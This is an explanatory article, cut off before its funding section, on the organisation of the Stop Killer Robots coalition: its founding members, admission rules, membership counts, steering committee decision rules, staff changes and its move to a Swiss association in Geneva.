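# How Stop Killer Robots is organised: members, steering committee, secretariat and funding

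## The founding organisations and the growth of the membership

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons systems, which campaigners call killer robots. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Seven organisations founded the coalition in October 2012, and by the end of 2025 it had 301 member organisations in 76 countries, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

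The coalition wants states to prohibit some of these weapons and regulate the others. Its *Annual Report 2023* (2024) calls for prohibiting those that would target people and those that would operate without meaningful human control. In 2025 the coalition widened its work to include AI systems that help armed forces find targets and make decisions, but the treaty remains its primary objective.

Since 2014 diplomats have discussed the subject mainly in Geneva, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols ban or restrict weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), states at the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding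 rules.

### The model and the founding

The founders modelled the coalition's structure on two earlier campaigns. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines pressed for what became the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, and the Cluster Munition Coalition did the same for the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. In this model, many organisations campaign under one name for one demand, each with its own staff and in its own country, while a small committee sets the strategy. According to Wareham's (2013) *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch told the coalition's first conference that in such campaigns a broad group of NGOs leads the way, finds a core of friendly governments, and works with the International Committee of the Red Cross and UN agencies. Goose, who chaired both earlier campaigns, thought leadership was necessary but expected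 the wider coalition's actions to make the difference.

Goose recognised that the comparison had a limit. Landmines and cluster munitions were already in use, and campaigners could point to the victims, but fully autonomous weapons barely existed in 2013. As a precedent for a pre-emptive ban, he turned to the 1995 CCW protocol prohibiting blinding lasers.

Academics took up the issue before the large NGOs did. In 2009 Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with Peter Asaro, Jürgen Altmann and Rob Sparrow. They wrote papers and Sharkey talked to the press. He told the 2013 conference that this had mostly felt like "shouting down a wind tunnel".

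On 19 October 2012, representatives of seven NGOs met in New York and agreed to form a coalition. The seven were Article 36, Human Rights Watch, ICRAC, IKV Pax Christi, Mines Action Canada, the Nobel Women's Initiative and the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. According to *Our first year of campaigning*, by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (the coalition's earlier name), they also formed its steering committee at that meeting. The Association for Aid and Relief Japan (AAR Japan) and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) joined the committee soon afterwards.

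The public launch followed in London on 23 April 2013. The day before, about 65 campaigners from 30 NGOs, most of them British, had met there to discuss the plan. Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), the launch statement, demanded a pre-emptive and comprehensive ban on the development, production and use of these weapons. It also introduced the nine organisations then on the committee:

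- Human Rights Watch, which investigates abuses around the world, had helped to lead both earlier campaigns. It supplied the coordinator, Mary Wareham, and the first detailed NGO report on the subject, *Losing Humanity* (November 2012).
- ICRAC brought technical knowledge. Its members are scientists, roboticists, ethicists and lawyers.
- Article 36 is a small British organisation that researches the harm weapons do and lobbies against it. It had called for a ban in March 2012, and its director, Thomas Nash, had coordinated the Cluster Munition Coalition for seven years.
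- IKV Pax Christi, a Dutch peace organisation now called PAX, co-founded the Cluster Munition Coalition and had published a report on drones and robots in warfare in 2011.
- Mines Action Canada is itself a coalition, of more than 35 Canadian NGOs. Its director, Paul Hannon, drew a lesson from landmines in Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013): campaigners should not wait for a global crisis before they act.
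- The Nobel Women's Initiative, which Jody Williams and five other Nobel peace laureates set up in 2006, lent the prestige of the prize. Williams had won it for the landmine campaign.
- The Pugwash Conferences bring scientists together to work for the elimination of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and gave the coalition a link to that older field of disarmament.
- AAR Japan is an aid organisation, founded in 1979, that had played a central part in persuading Japan to join the Mine Ban Treaty.
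- WILPF, the oldest women's peace organisation in the world, came with a programme of general disarmament and with national sections of its own.

Six of the nine founding organisations had worked in the campaigns against landmines or cluster munitions, or had a leading figure who had. The launch statement's profiles include no such experience for the other three, ICRAC, Pugwash and WILPF. The four national organisations came from Britain, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands, so the coalition began with experienced campaigners from rich countries and had to recruit members elsewhere.

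### How an organisation joins

Any NGO may apply to join Stop Killer Robots. The coalition's *Become a member organisation* lists three steps: endorse the call to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons, agree to follow the Membership Agreement and Code of Conduct, and submit an application form. The coalition charges no joining or annual fee, though it welcomes money, time and expertise. The landmine and cluster munition campaigns, which now work together as the ICBL-CMC, list the same three steps in nearly the same words in *Become a Member*.

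Stop Killer Robots' *Membership Procedures*, which date from 2021, govern how the coalition handles applications. Staff review the application form and may check the applicant's statements or ask for more documents. The steering committee, which acts as the coalition's board, then approves or refuses the application, and staff tell the applicant the result. The committee may refuse an organisation that gave misleading information, that has taken part in fraud or other illegal activity, or whose past or present conduct might damage the coalition's reputation, and it may also refuse on grounds that the procedures don't list.

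A new member promises to work for the treaty and to follow the two documents it has accepted. Stop Killer Robots' *Code of Conduct* (2021) forbids all harassment, online and in person. In return, the coalition lists the member on its website, adds it to the internal mailing list, announces that it has joined and puts it in touch with other members in its country or region. Members can also apply for small grants, but the procedures do not give them a vote.

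A member may leave at any time by email. The steering committee may expel a member, in its "sole discretion", for breaking the code, obstructing the coalition's work, misusing the coalition's name or logo, or fundamentally changing position on autonomous weapons. Fraud and illegal activity are also grounds, and the text covers "involvement or accusation", so on paper an unproven allegation is enough. The procedures provide no appeal.

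The rules were much less detailed three years earlier. Under the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Terms of Reference* (2018), an NGO filled in a brief form committing it to the campaign's goal. Staff then consulted a sub-committee on members and made a recommendation to the steering committee, which decided. There was no fee then either. The document has no code of conduct, grounds for refusal or procedure for expelling a member.

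The goal that members sign up to has also changed. In 2018 it was still the pre-emptive ban called for at the London launch. A new statement of vision from November 2020, reproduced in Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2020* (2022), called for an instrument that prohibits machines that determine whom to kill and requires meaningful human control over the use of force. In the 2021 procedures and on the current joining page, the goal is a treaty with both prohibitions and regulations. An organisation willing to accept some autonomous weapons under strict rules can sign the present form, but could hardly have signed the 2018 one in good faith.

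Companies, think tanks, media outlets, politicians and officials cannot join, but they may become endorsers, who publicly support the call for a treaty. In 2018 the coalition urged robotics companies to declare that they would not develop such weapons, as the Canadian firm Clearpath Robotics had done in 2014, and referred individual experts to ICRAC. The 2021 procedures let individuals endorse directly and created an academic partner category for universities, university clinics and related groups, including the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School. A separate pledge for parliamentarians commits them to press their governments for negotiations. It had 132 signatories in 17 countries by March 2025.

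The boundary is less strict in practice than it looks. Stop Killer Robots' published list of members includes Pressenza, an international press agency, and Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators. The committee presumably looks at an applicant's legal form, which would allow a non-profit news agency to join but not a newspaper company.

### What the membership figures count

The coalition had 48 members within months of its launch. The table gives the totals since then.

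| Date | Member organisations | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2013 | 48 | 23 |
| 2015 | over 55 | – |
| April 2018 | over 60 | – |
| October 2018 | 86 | 49 |
| January 2019 | 88 | 50 |
| During 2019 | 113 | 57 |
| Later in 2019 | over 130 | 60 |
| March 2020 | about 150 | about 63 |
| March 2021 | 174 | 66 |
| March 2022 | 183 | 66 |
| October 2022 | 190 | 67 |
| March 2023 | 232 | 70 |
| March 2024 | 253 | 70 |
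| March 2025 | 274 | 71 |
| December 2025 | 301 | 76 |

After the first rush, membership grew slowly for more than four years, then more than doubled between April 2018 and the end of 2019. The March 2020 figure of 150 organisations in 63 countries is calculated from the coalition's statement that it had 16% more organisations and 5% more countries in March 2021 than a year earlier. Digital Watch's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, an undated directory entry, gives the same numbers.

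Membership then grew by only 5% in the year to March 2022, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2021* (2024). It grew by 49 organisations the following year, based on the total in *Annual Report 2022* (2024), which was the largest absolute increase of the decade apart from 2019. Most of these organisations joined late in the year, as Stop Killer Robots (2022) told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2022 that it had 190 members, and the total rose by 42 in less than six months.

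Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities 2018* (2021) gives 100 members in 54 countries "by the end of the year", which is hard to reconcile with two other counts. Wareham (2018), in *Statement on the Way Forward*, counted 87 members in 49 countries in November 2018, and Human Rights Watch's *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to Killer Robots* (2019) gave 88 in 50 on 22 January 2019. The figures agree if "the year" means the coalition's financial year, which then ended on 31 March. This is a guess, so the table leaves out the figure of 100.

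Current publicity gives lower membership figures than the annual reports. A 2026 Stop Killer Robots press statement still cited "270+ NGOs", and the website's list has "more than 250". The website's figure includes academic partners as well as NGOs, whereas the annual reports count "member organisations". It is unclear whether the 301 includes the university clinics.

A bigger problem is that each admission counts as one, whatever the size of the organisation. Avaaz, an online campaigning organisation, joined in the year to March 2025 with nearly 69 million members of its own, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* (2025). It added one to the total, as did Sparvnästet, a hackerspace in Stockholm. The Norwegian Peace Council, an umbrella for 19 peace organisations, also has a single entry.

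Some organisations have more than one entry on the published membership list. WILPF's sections in Germany and Kenya are listed separately, as several of its national sections already were in 2018. Human Rights Watch, a founder, has further entries for France and Japan, and two regional Quaker meetings in Australia count as two members. The total is therefore a poor guide to how many people support the coalition, and it somewhat overstates the number of independent organisations. It also shows little about how active members are, since joining requires only a form and a promise.

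The number of countries is a better measure of reach, and it has clearly grown since 2013. The published list covers at least 20 countries in Europe, 18 in Africa and 10 in Latin America, with others in Asia, the Middle East, North America and Oceania. Membership within these regions is uneven. Nigeria alone has at least 13 member organisations, many of them local groups that work mainly on women's rights, development or the environment rather than disarmament. The campaign also has members in some of the states that the launch statement singled out for their progress towards autonomous weapons, including Russia, Britain and the United States.

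These totals exclude the Youth Network, which the coalition launched in August 2020. The network lets individuals join a coalition that otherwise admits only organisations, and is open to students, volunteers and young professionals under 30 who do not belong to a member organisation. It had 67 members in March 2024, 154 in 50 countries a year later, and 210 in 53 countries at the end of 2025. Members write articles, attend conferences with the coalition's sponsorship and address diplomats in the network's name. Their most recent address to diplomats is the network's *Statement to informal exchanges on AI MD* (2026), which they prepared for talks on military AI in Geneva in June 2026.

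## The steering committee: powers, decision rules and changing composition

A steering committee of twelve member organisations governs Stop Killer Robots. The committee, not the wider coalition, chooses its members. The latest full public text of its rules appears to be the October 2018 terms of reference, which updated a version the committee agreed at the London launch in 2013. Newer terms exist but are available only on request, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*. This was already the practice in late 2019, according to an older page, Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *About us*. The coalition has since become a Swiss association, and some of the 2018 rules may no longer apply.

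### What the committee controls

The 2018 terms of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots give the committee eight tasks. It appoints its own members and fills all other posts. It plans the strategy, develops policy, and approves the budget, fundraising proposals and financial reports. It must also approve any document issued in the coalition's name and every NGO's application to join. Finally, the committee evaluates the work, oversees the staff and makes sure the coalition meets its legal and financial obligations.

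Some of the organisations that oversaw the staff also employed or hosted them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots activity report for 2018 shows that Human Rights Watch employed the coordinator that year and Mines Action Canada hosted the project officer. Both organisations had seats on the committee. Article 36 kept its seat when it took over the coordination in 2021. After its coordinator stepped down in January 2024, the committee's members coordinated the staff themselves, according to the Stop Killer Robots annual report for 2023.

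Organisations hold the seats and send one or two representatives each. In 2018 Steve Goose and Bonnie Docherty represented Human Rights Watch, and Noel Sharkey and Peter Asaro represented ICRAC. The terms name every member's representatives, but the current web page lists only the organisations.

To qualify for a seat, an organisation needs expertise in a relevant subject, practical experience in a field such as finance or law, or staff with time to spare. The coalition does not pay committee members for their work, so in practice they all need some staff time, which large organisations can find more easily. A member that misses more than three meetings in a row, or ignores the committee's messages for more than six months, faces a review and may have to step down. The terms set no limit on how long an active member may stay.

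Later annual reports describe the committee's duties more briefly. The Stop Killer Robots report for the year to March 2023 lists membership, small grants, finance and human resources, along with guidance on policy and strategy. The equivalent list in the 2025 report omits finance. This may be a drafting error or may reflect the new secretariat's larger role in managing money. The committee probably still approves the budget.

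### How the committee decides

The committee first tries to reach consensus. If that fails, it decides by a simple majority vote of the members present. At in-person meetings, more than half of all members must attend for a decision to be valid.

A third of the committee could decide a question for the whole coalition if attendance was low and the members present could not agree. With twelve members, as now, a quorum is seven and a majority of that quorum is four. With nine members, as in 2023 and 2025, the quorum is five and the majority is three. These figures are based on the 2018 rules, and later committees may have different ones. The 2018 terms do not require a larger majority for any decision, even appointing or removing a committee member.

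For electronic decisions, the committee instead treats silence as assent. A proposal sent by email passes unless somebody objects, even if most members never read it. Members should receive a draft at least a week before they have to decide, but urgent documents such as media statements are exempt. Treating silence as assent is practical for unpaid representatives in several time zones, who may have to agree on a statement while diplomats are still in session. It also gives a lot of influence to whoever writes the proposals, who in 2018 would often have been the coordinator.

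The terms do not make clear which rule covers a conference call. In 2018 the committee aimed to meet in person twice a year, in April and October, and by telephone every six weeks. By 2023 it was meeting online monthly and holding an annual strategy retreat. If online meetings count as electronic decision-making, the quorum may apply to only a small part of the committee's business.

Ordinary members take part only through consultation. The committee promises to consult the "relevant" member organisations broadly before taking significant decisions on "core policy and process", but it decides which members are relevant and does not have to follow their advice. The coalition has since made at least two such decisions. In November 2020 it adopted the new vision that moved it away from a simple ban, and in 2025 it extended its work to AI systems that help armed forces choose targets. The passages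 in the annual reports that announce these changes attribute them to the campaign as a whole and do not mention a consultation. One may well have taken place, but outsiders cannot judge from the reports how much say the members had.

### Who has sat on the committee

The committee has had between nine and twelve members since the launch. In 2018 it wanted no more than "a dozen", so that it could still take decisions easily.

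| Date | Members | Joined since the previous date | Left since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | 9 | Human Rights Watch, Article 36, ICRAC, Mines Action Canada, PAX, AAR Japan, WILPF, Nobel Women's Initiative, Pugwash | – |
| October 2018 | 11 | Amnesty International, SEHLAC | – |
| November 2023 | 9 | – | Nobel Women's Initiative, Pugwash |
| December 2025 | 9 | CYMEF, Protection | AAR Japan, WILPF |
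| October 2026 | 12 | Norwegian People's Aid, Privacy International, Soka Gakkai International | – |

The text of the 2018 terms gives the steering committee ten members, but the list at the end has eleven. Eleven is correct, since Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee members* (2018), from the same month, lists the same eleven.

Amnesty International and SEHLAC joined the steering committee between May 2014 and October 2018. SEHLAC is a network of Latin American and Caribbean NGOs that work on armed violence, and the Colombian Campaign to Ban Landmines represents it on the committee. The earlier date comes from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots press release *Time for international action on killer robots*, which still lists the original nine members. A later Stop Killer Robots web page describes Amnesty as "a co-founder", but the campaign's 2013 launch statement does not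 list it among the committee members.

The Nobel Women's Initiative probably left the steering committee between November 2019 and March 2021. The committee still had eleven members in November 2019. For the year that began in April 2021, Stop Killer Robots listed ten, including Pugwash "until August 2021" but not the Nobel Women's Initiative.

AAR Japan and WILPF left between April 2024 and March 2025, and CYMEF and Protection joined in the same period. The Stop Killer Robots report for that year refers only to "a change in the governance". The changes may not have happened all at once. An undated page, Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee*, lists nine organisations but describes the committee as three international NGOs, one regional network and six national NGOs, a total of ten. That description would fit a committee that WILPF had left but AAR Japan had not, although this is a guess.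 None of these sources gives a reason for any of the four departures.

Five of the nine organisations on the committee in 2013 remain: Human Rights Watch, Article 36, ICRAC, Mines Action Canada and PAX. All five were at the New York meeting in October 2012, so they have helped to govern the coalition for fourteen years.

### The recruitment rounds of 2023 and 2026

In September 2023 the committee advertised for up to three new members. *Join our team* (Jones, 2023) invited organisations that worked on disarmament and peace or on the harms of new technology, and mentioned expertise in technology and race, ethics or social justice. The full description from Stop Killer Robots also welcomed experience in human resources, finance, law and fundraising. NGOs outside the coalition could apply if they intended to join it.

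Each organisation on the steering committee had a representative who had to attend the monthly meeting and the annual retreat, and join a subcommittee that also met monthly and assigned further tasks. The organisation was also expected to campaign internationally, for example by lobbying states or publishing reports. It had to be committed to diversity within its own ranks, with "clear priorities and action plans".

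Two organisations joined after this call. The Cultural Youth Movement Education Foundation (CYMEF) is Nigerian and is present in nearly 90 universities and colleges. Protection, a disarmament NGO in Egypt and France, joined the landmine campaign in 1998 and co-founded the Cluster Munition Coalition. The committee still had nine members because two existing members left, and it soon needed more.

The second call, Stop Killer Robots' *Join our Steering Committee*, appeared on the volunteering site Idealist in May 2026. The committee wanted three organisations that worked on humanitarian disarmament or on AI in the use of force. It looked for knowledge of digital rights, AI technology, international law, media, research or the protection of civilians, and no longer mentioned finance, personnel or fundraising. The main responsibilities, which in 2023 had been strategy, policy and governance,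 were now strategy, policy, campaigning and media work. These changes were probably made because the new secretariat in Geneva had taken over financial and personnel work from Mines Action Canada. The advertisement put the time required at "a few hours per month", though the longer description that accompanied it may have asked for more.

By October 2026 the committee had three new members. Norwegian People's Aid, which the Norwegian labour movement founded in 1939, works on mine action, disarmament, development and relief. Privacy International investigates government surveillance and challenges it in court, which fits the coalition's wider interest in how armed forces use personal data. Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation with more than 12 million members, had already worked closely with the coalition. The two hosted a forum on race and disarmament in October 2020, and Soka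 Gakkai International later helped bring young campaigners to a conference in Vienna.

### Chair, treasurer and subcommittees

In 2018 the committee had "little interest" in appointing a chair. Members could take turns running meetings, while the coordinator maintained the budget and made sure someone took notes. Within a few years the committee had a chair. Maria Pia Devoto, who had represented SEHLAC at the coalition's 2019 global meeting in Berlin, signed the opening message of the annual report for the year to March 2025 as chair. The same report lists Peter Asaro, one of ICRAC's founders, as vice-chair. The report for 2025 opens with a message from the executive director and still lists Asaro as vice-chair. The 2018 terms predate both posts, so they do not set out the posts' powers or how long the holders serve.

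The post of treasurer is older. The committee appointed Paul Hannon of Mines Action Canada to it in April 2018, when his organisation began to receive and pay out the coalition's money. Mines Action Canada was still listed as treasurer in the 2023 recruitment call.

The first two subcommittees also date from April 2018, one for strategy and policy and the other for members and stakeholders, including applications to join. By 2023 the subcommittees open to new members were Finance and Funding, Human Resources, and DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). The coalition hired its first dedicated staff member in June 2018, and five years later it had a team to manage and more money to account for.

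### Representation and accountability

A committee that picks its own members can keep people who know the treaty process and can act quickly. In December 2018 the committee decided to hold the coalition's first international gathering since 2014, and nearly 100 campaigners met in Berlin three months later. Elections would be hard to organise fairly. If each organisation had one vote, a local group would have as much say as Avaaz, and organisations with several entries on the membership list would vote several times. Since joining is free and easy, a faction could recruit friendly groups before a vote, although the committee could refuse them.

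Ordinary members cannot remove a steering committee they disagree with, which is a weakness of the coalition's structure. The committee also decides which organisations may join and is responsible for the small grants that many of them seek. A member that objects to the coalition's direction can argue its case or leave, but members that depend on the grants may hesitate to do either.

Members can voice their views at global meetings, but these are not general assemblies in the usual sense. The Berlin programme, reproduced in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2020), consisted of panels, workshops and joint planning, with no election or budget vote. Of the 20 panel speakers listed, 11 came from organisations on the committee and two were staff. Some of the 28 participants who answered a survey afterwards asked for better representation on panels, which had a balance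 of men and women but few people of colour and little regional diversity.

The coalition has recognised for years that organisations from richer countries also dominate the committee. The 2018 terms state a wish for more NGOs from the Global South, "particularly Africa and the Middle East". In June 2020, during the Black Lives Matter protests, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots admitted that neither it nor wider civil society had dealt with racism within their own organisations, and promised to examine its internal structures. The DEI subcommittee existed by 2023, and both recruitment calls encouraged applicants from underrepresented backgrounds.

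These efforts have had some effect. None of the nine organisations on the committee in 2013 was based mainly in the Global South, and only SEHLAC was in 2018 and 2023. CYMEF and Protection, which came from the two regions that the 2018 terms had singled out, raised the number to three out of nine. The count is crude, because Protection also has a base in France and international organisations have sections in poorer countries. WILPF's African sections, for example, had done much of the coalition's early work in Africa, so the committee lost a link with the continent when WILPF left, just as CYMEF provided a new one.

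The 2026 round reversed part of the gain, cutting the South's share of the committee from a third to a quarter. The advertisement had specifically welcomed organisations from the "Global Majority", a term for people of African, Asian, Latin American and other non-European descent, but the three newcomers have their headquarters in Norway, Britain and Japan. Under the 2018 rules, the South's three members could have carried a vote in 2025 at a meeting that just met the quorum, but in a committee of twelve they would need one more vote. The committee has reached the maximum size it preferred in 2018. If that limit still holds, another organisation from Africa, Asia or Latin America can join only when a current member leaves.

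## From a host organisation to an independent secretariat in Geneva

For the first twelve years of Stop Killer Robots, member organisations provided its coordinator. From 2018 one of them, Mines Action Canada, also managed the coalition's money and legal obligations. An executive director in Geneva has led the work since January 2025, and a Swiss association took over the administration that August.

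### Coordinators from member organisations

Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the coalition from October 2012 to March 2021. She was also advocacy director of the organisation's Arms Division during this time, according to Human Rights Watch's *Mary Wareham*. She explained in *Passing the Baton* that she stepped down because the pandemic had hastened her long-planned move home from the United States to New Zealand. She stayed at Human Rights Watch.

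Article 36 then took over, with Richard Moyes as coordinator. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots annual report for that year describes the change as a move towards "one voice, many faces" that would better reflect the nature of a coalition. Three staff managers gained more direct leadership of work with members, governments and the media respectively. Article 36 had already worked on two treaties and two political declarations about weapons and the protection of civilians.

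Moyes stepped down in January 2024. The Stop Killer Robots annual report for that year gives no reason. A few months earlier he had been in a dispute with Ousman Noor, the government relations manager, according to emails that Jack Poulson published in his newsletter. Moyes had told colleagues that Noor had left the team, and on 30 October 2023 Noor wrote to them to correct what he called a misleading statement about his employment. The annual report lists Noor as a member of staff until January 2024 and does not mention the dispute. Connecting the dispute with Moyes's departure would be speculation.

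The steering committee coordinated the staff itself for the next year. The coalition had incorporated its Swiss association in 2023, so by then it was already preparing for independence. Moyes's departure may have hastened the move away from host organisations, but it did not start it.

### The executive director

The committee advertised for an executive director in 2024, with applications due by 6 September. Stop Killer Robots' *Job Description* (2024) states that the director reports to the committee and manages the strategy, staff, programmes and finances. She raises money, prepares the annual budget with the managers and the committee's finance subcommittee, and keeps spending within it. She also recruits staff, reviews their performance each year and gives the committee the information it needs to make decisions. The new director also had to "finalize the incorporation of Stop Killer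 Robots as a Swiss non-profit".

A coordinator answered both to an employer and to a committee on which that employer sat. The committee could remove Wareham or Moyes as coordinator, but could not dismiss them from their jobs. The executive director answers only to the committee, and no member organisation gains influence by being her employer. However, the coalition has given up the support a coordinator could get from an established organisation, such as colleagues with legal expertise and existing contacts with governments.

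The new post also partly reversed the approach of 2021. The director is the "primary spokesperson" and should become the coalition's recognised public face, but she must also ensure that members from different regions and fields represent it. That passage refers to "both campaigns", which does not fit Stop Killer Robots, so the committee probably adapted the text from a job description at the ICBL-CMC, the joint landmine and cluster munition campaign.

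Nicole van Rooijen took up the post in January 2025. She had spent more than a decade at the International Committee of the Red Cross, most recently as head of protection for Asia and the Pacific, and had worked in places including Afghanistan, Colombia and Gaza. She is the first person from outside the member organisations to lead the coalition. Stop Killer Robots' *Introducing our new Executive Director* welcomed a "new era" but did not explain why the coalition had chosen a director over another coordinator. The advertised contract was for one year with a possible extension. Van Rooijen was still in post in October 2026, so the committee presumably extended her contract.

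### The staff

Isabelle Jones became the first full-time staff member in June 2018, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Our team*. Clare Conboy, who ran media and communications for several years, also joined that year. Noor followed in September 2020 as the first government relations manager, based in Geneva. The team then grew quickly, mainly because the coalition set up a research team at the end of 2021.

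The table is based on the staff lists in the annual reports and on the coalition's website. It includes the coordinator or executive director but not consultants or people who had already left.

| Date | Staff | Researchers among them |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 5 | 0 |
| March 2022 | 8 | 3 |
| March 2023 | 9 | 3 |
| March 2024 | 7 | 3 |
| After August 2025 | 8 | 2 |
| October 2026 | 5 | 0 |

In March 2024 the seven staff were the research manager, two researchers, Jones as outreach manager, Conboy on media, a digital communications officer, and a projects and logistics officer. Nobody was listed for government relations after Noor left. Jones later took on that work as head of government relations and advocacy.

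By October 2026 Jones no longer appeared on the coalition's staff page. The five people listed by Stop Killer Robots were van Rooijen, Conboy as head of campaigns and partnerships, Elizabeth Minor as head of policy, Salena Barry as international communications lead, and Charlotte Akin, who worked on programmes and engagement with members. There was also a communications consultant, Oliver Wood. Minor had come from Article 36 in August 2025, so the staff still had close ties to the committee's members.

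Digital Watch's *Stop Killer Robots* gives an office address on Place Cornavin in Geneva, but van Rooijen was the only one of the five people in the secretariat who lived in the city. Conboy, Minor and Barry were in London, and Akin was in Ontario.

Recruitment in 2026 for two posts in Geneva should change this balance. In July, the coalition advertised for a new head of government relations and advocacy, who works with diplomats in Geneva and New York, coordinates the members' lobbying and helps raise money from governments. Candidates must already have the right to work in Switzerland, because Stop Killer Robots cannot sponsor visas. This rules out many people from Africa, Asia and Latin America, although in the same advertisement the coalition encourages applicants from underrepresented backgrounds.

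In the autumn the coalition also sought a head of communications and resource mobilisation (fundraising), according to Stop Killer Robots' *Latest news*. The October staff page lists nobody in either post. Unless the page was out of date, the coalition had no head of government relations a few weeks before the CCW's Review Conference.

### Automated Decision Research

The coalition officially launched its research and monitoring team, Automated Decision Research, in 2022. The team's main product is an online monitor of state positions, which briefly describes each country's views on a treaty and its part in international talks. Campaigners can use it to decide which governments to lobby. Human Rights Watch had done similar work while it coordinated the coalition, and published a survey of 97 countries in August 2020.

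The monitor covered 135 countries in March 2023 and 186 a year later, 117 of which supported negotiating a treaty. By March 2025 it covered all 193 UN member states, plus Palestine and the Holy See. The researchers also built a database of weapons with autonomous features, sent members a weekly news briefing, and wrote reports. According to the Stop Killer Robots report for 2024, they analysed the views on autonomous weapons that 58 states submitted to the UN Secretary-General that year and found that 47 supported some form of prohibition or regulation.

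The team seems to have shrunk in stages. The staff page that the coalition published after August 2025 did not list the team's manager, Catherine Connolly, but still listed the researchers Sai Bourothu and Gugu Dube. By October 2026, both researchers and the team's section were gone from the page. The coalition has given no public reason.

The coalition has probably dissolved the separate Automated Decision Research team and divided its work between other staff, while keeping the name for the website. The best evidence is the July 2026 job advertisement, which makes the head of government relations responsible for the website and the monitor of state positions, and for planning a similar monitor on military AI. Research is also part of Minor's job as head of policy. Stop Killer Robots' research page lists new briefing papers on the Pacific island states in August 2026 and on South-East Asia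 in October. The coalition may have made the change to save money, but no source confirms this.

Under the new arrangement, the person who lobbies governments will also decide which of them count as supporters of a treaty. This is a drawback because that person will be recording the results of their own lobbying, though the advertisement does require a "consistent methodology".

### Mines Action Canada as legal host

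In October 2018 the steering committee saw no "compelling need" to register the coalition as a legal entity. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' terms of reference, registration might eventually be necessary but was cumbersome and slow. Without legal status, the coalition could not hold money, sign contracts or employ anyone in its own name.

Mines Action Canada, a registered Canadian non-profit corporation, was the coalition's fiscal and legal sponsor. It handled the money and, at least in its later years as host, managed human resources. Every payment needed signatures from both Mines Action Canada and the coordinator. The arrangement spared the coalition the work of building its own administration but made it dependent on one member. If Mines Action Canada had withdrawn, the coalition would have needed another host before it could pay its bills.

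### When the coalition became a Swiss association

The coalition's documents appear to differ on when it became an association. The accounts in the Stop Killer Robots report for 2025 date the incorporation to 2023 and add that the association had no funds, staff or activities throughout 2024. But the report for the year to March 2024 describes the campaign as "not an independently registered entity". The next report describes it as "now" an association registered in Geneva, and the main text of the 2025 report gives 2025 as the year the incorporation was completed.

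Swiss law helps to explain the differences. Under Article 60 of the Swiss Civil Code, a non-commercial association acquires legal personality once its statutes show that it intends to exist as a corporate body, even if it has no money, staff or entry in a register. The founders could therefore have created the association in 2023 and left it empty while they prepared the transfer from Canada. In the later documents, "incorporation" probably refers to the remaining formalities and the transfer itself. The statement in the report for the year to March 2024 may have been carried over from the two previous reports, which contain the same sentence.

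The association began operating in August 2025, ahead of the plan to have it running independently by the first quarter of 2026. Van Rooijen had started seven months earlier, so another organisation presumably employed her at first. It was most likely Mines Action Canada, but her employer is not named in the reports.

It is also unclear what "registered" means. The coalition's website describes it as a "registered association", and Genève internationale, a website about the city's international organisations, uses similar wording, but the annual reports give no registration number. In the model statutes from CAGI, a centre that helps NGOs settle in Geneva, entry in the commercial register is an optional clause. Since January 2023, as CAGI notes in another version of the model, Swiss law also requires associations to register if they mainly collect or distribute money abroad for charitable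 or social purposes. This could apply to Stop Killer Robots, which gives grants to members in dozens of countries.

### What incorporation changes

The association can sign contracts, hire staff and open bank accounts in its own name. Payments no longer need the approval of Mines Action Canada, the former host, which still has a vote on the committee. The executive director and the committee have to meet the association's legal and financial obligations themselves.

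Liability has also changed. Under Article 75a of the Civil Code, the association's debts are payable only from its own assets, unless its statutes provide otherwise. A supplier or former employee with a claim would now pursue the association. Before, the claim would probably have fallen on Mines Action Canada, which had agreed to act for the campaign when it was not a legal entity.

Donors can also give directly to the association without going through a host in Canada. The City and the Canton of Geneva both currently support it, and having a local legal entity probably made it easier for them to contribute. Van Rooijen wrote in the 2025 report that the coalition would strengthen its governance in 2026, partly to broaden its "donor engagement".

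### Who belongs to the association

Incorporation could also have given ordinary member organisations more power, depending on who the association's legal members are. Article 64 of the Civil Code makes the general meeting an association's supreme body and lets a fifth of the members demand one. Under the articles that follow, members have equal votes. The meeting appoints the committee, unless the statutes provide otherwise, and can remove it for good cause.

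If all 301 organisations are legal members, they have rights that the 2018 terms of reference never gave them, including the right to call a meeting and try to remove the steering committee. If the only legal members are the twelve organisations on the committee, those twelve also make up the general meeting. The others would belong to the campaign but have no say in the association that runs it.

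No public source settles the question, and the coalition's annual reports do not reproduce its statutes. The statutes of Control Arms (2025), another international coalition with a Swiss association, show how the law works in practice. Its general assembly consists of "all the Members" and delegates management to a committee, but keeps the power to change the statutes. Such a clause could apply to an association with twelve members or one with 301, depending on how its statutes define a member.

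The evidence points towards the narrower membership. Neither annual report since the executive director's arrival mentions a general assembly, and the coalition still describes the steering committee as its "principal leadership and decision-making body". In May 2026, nine months after the association began operating, the committee filled its vacant seats by inviting applications, as it had in 2023. An election by 301 members would have been a major change, and the coalition would probably have announced it.

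## Where the money comes from and what the accounts show

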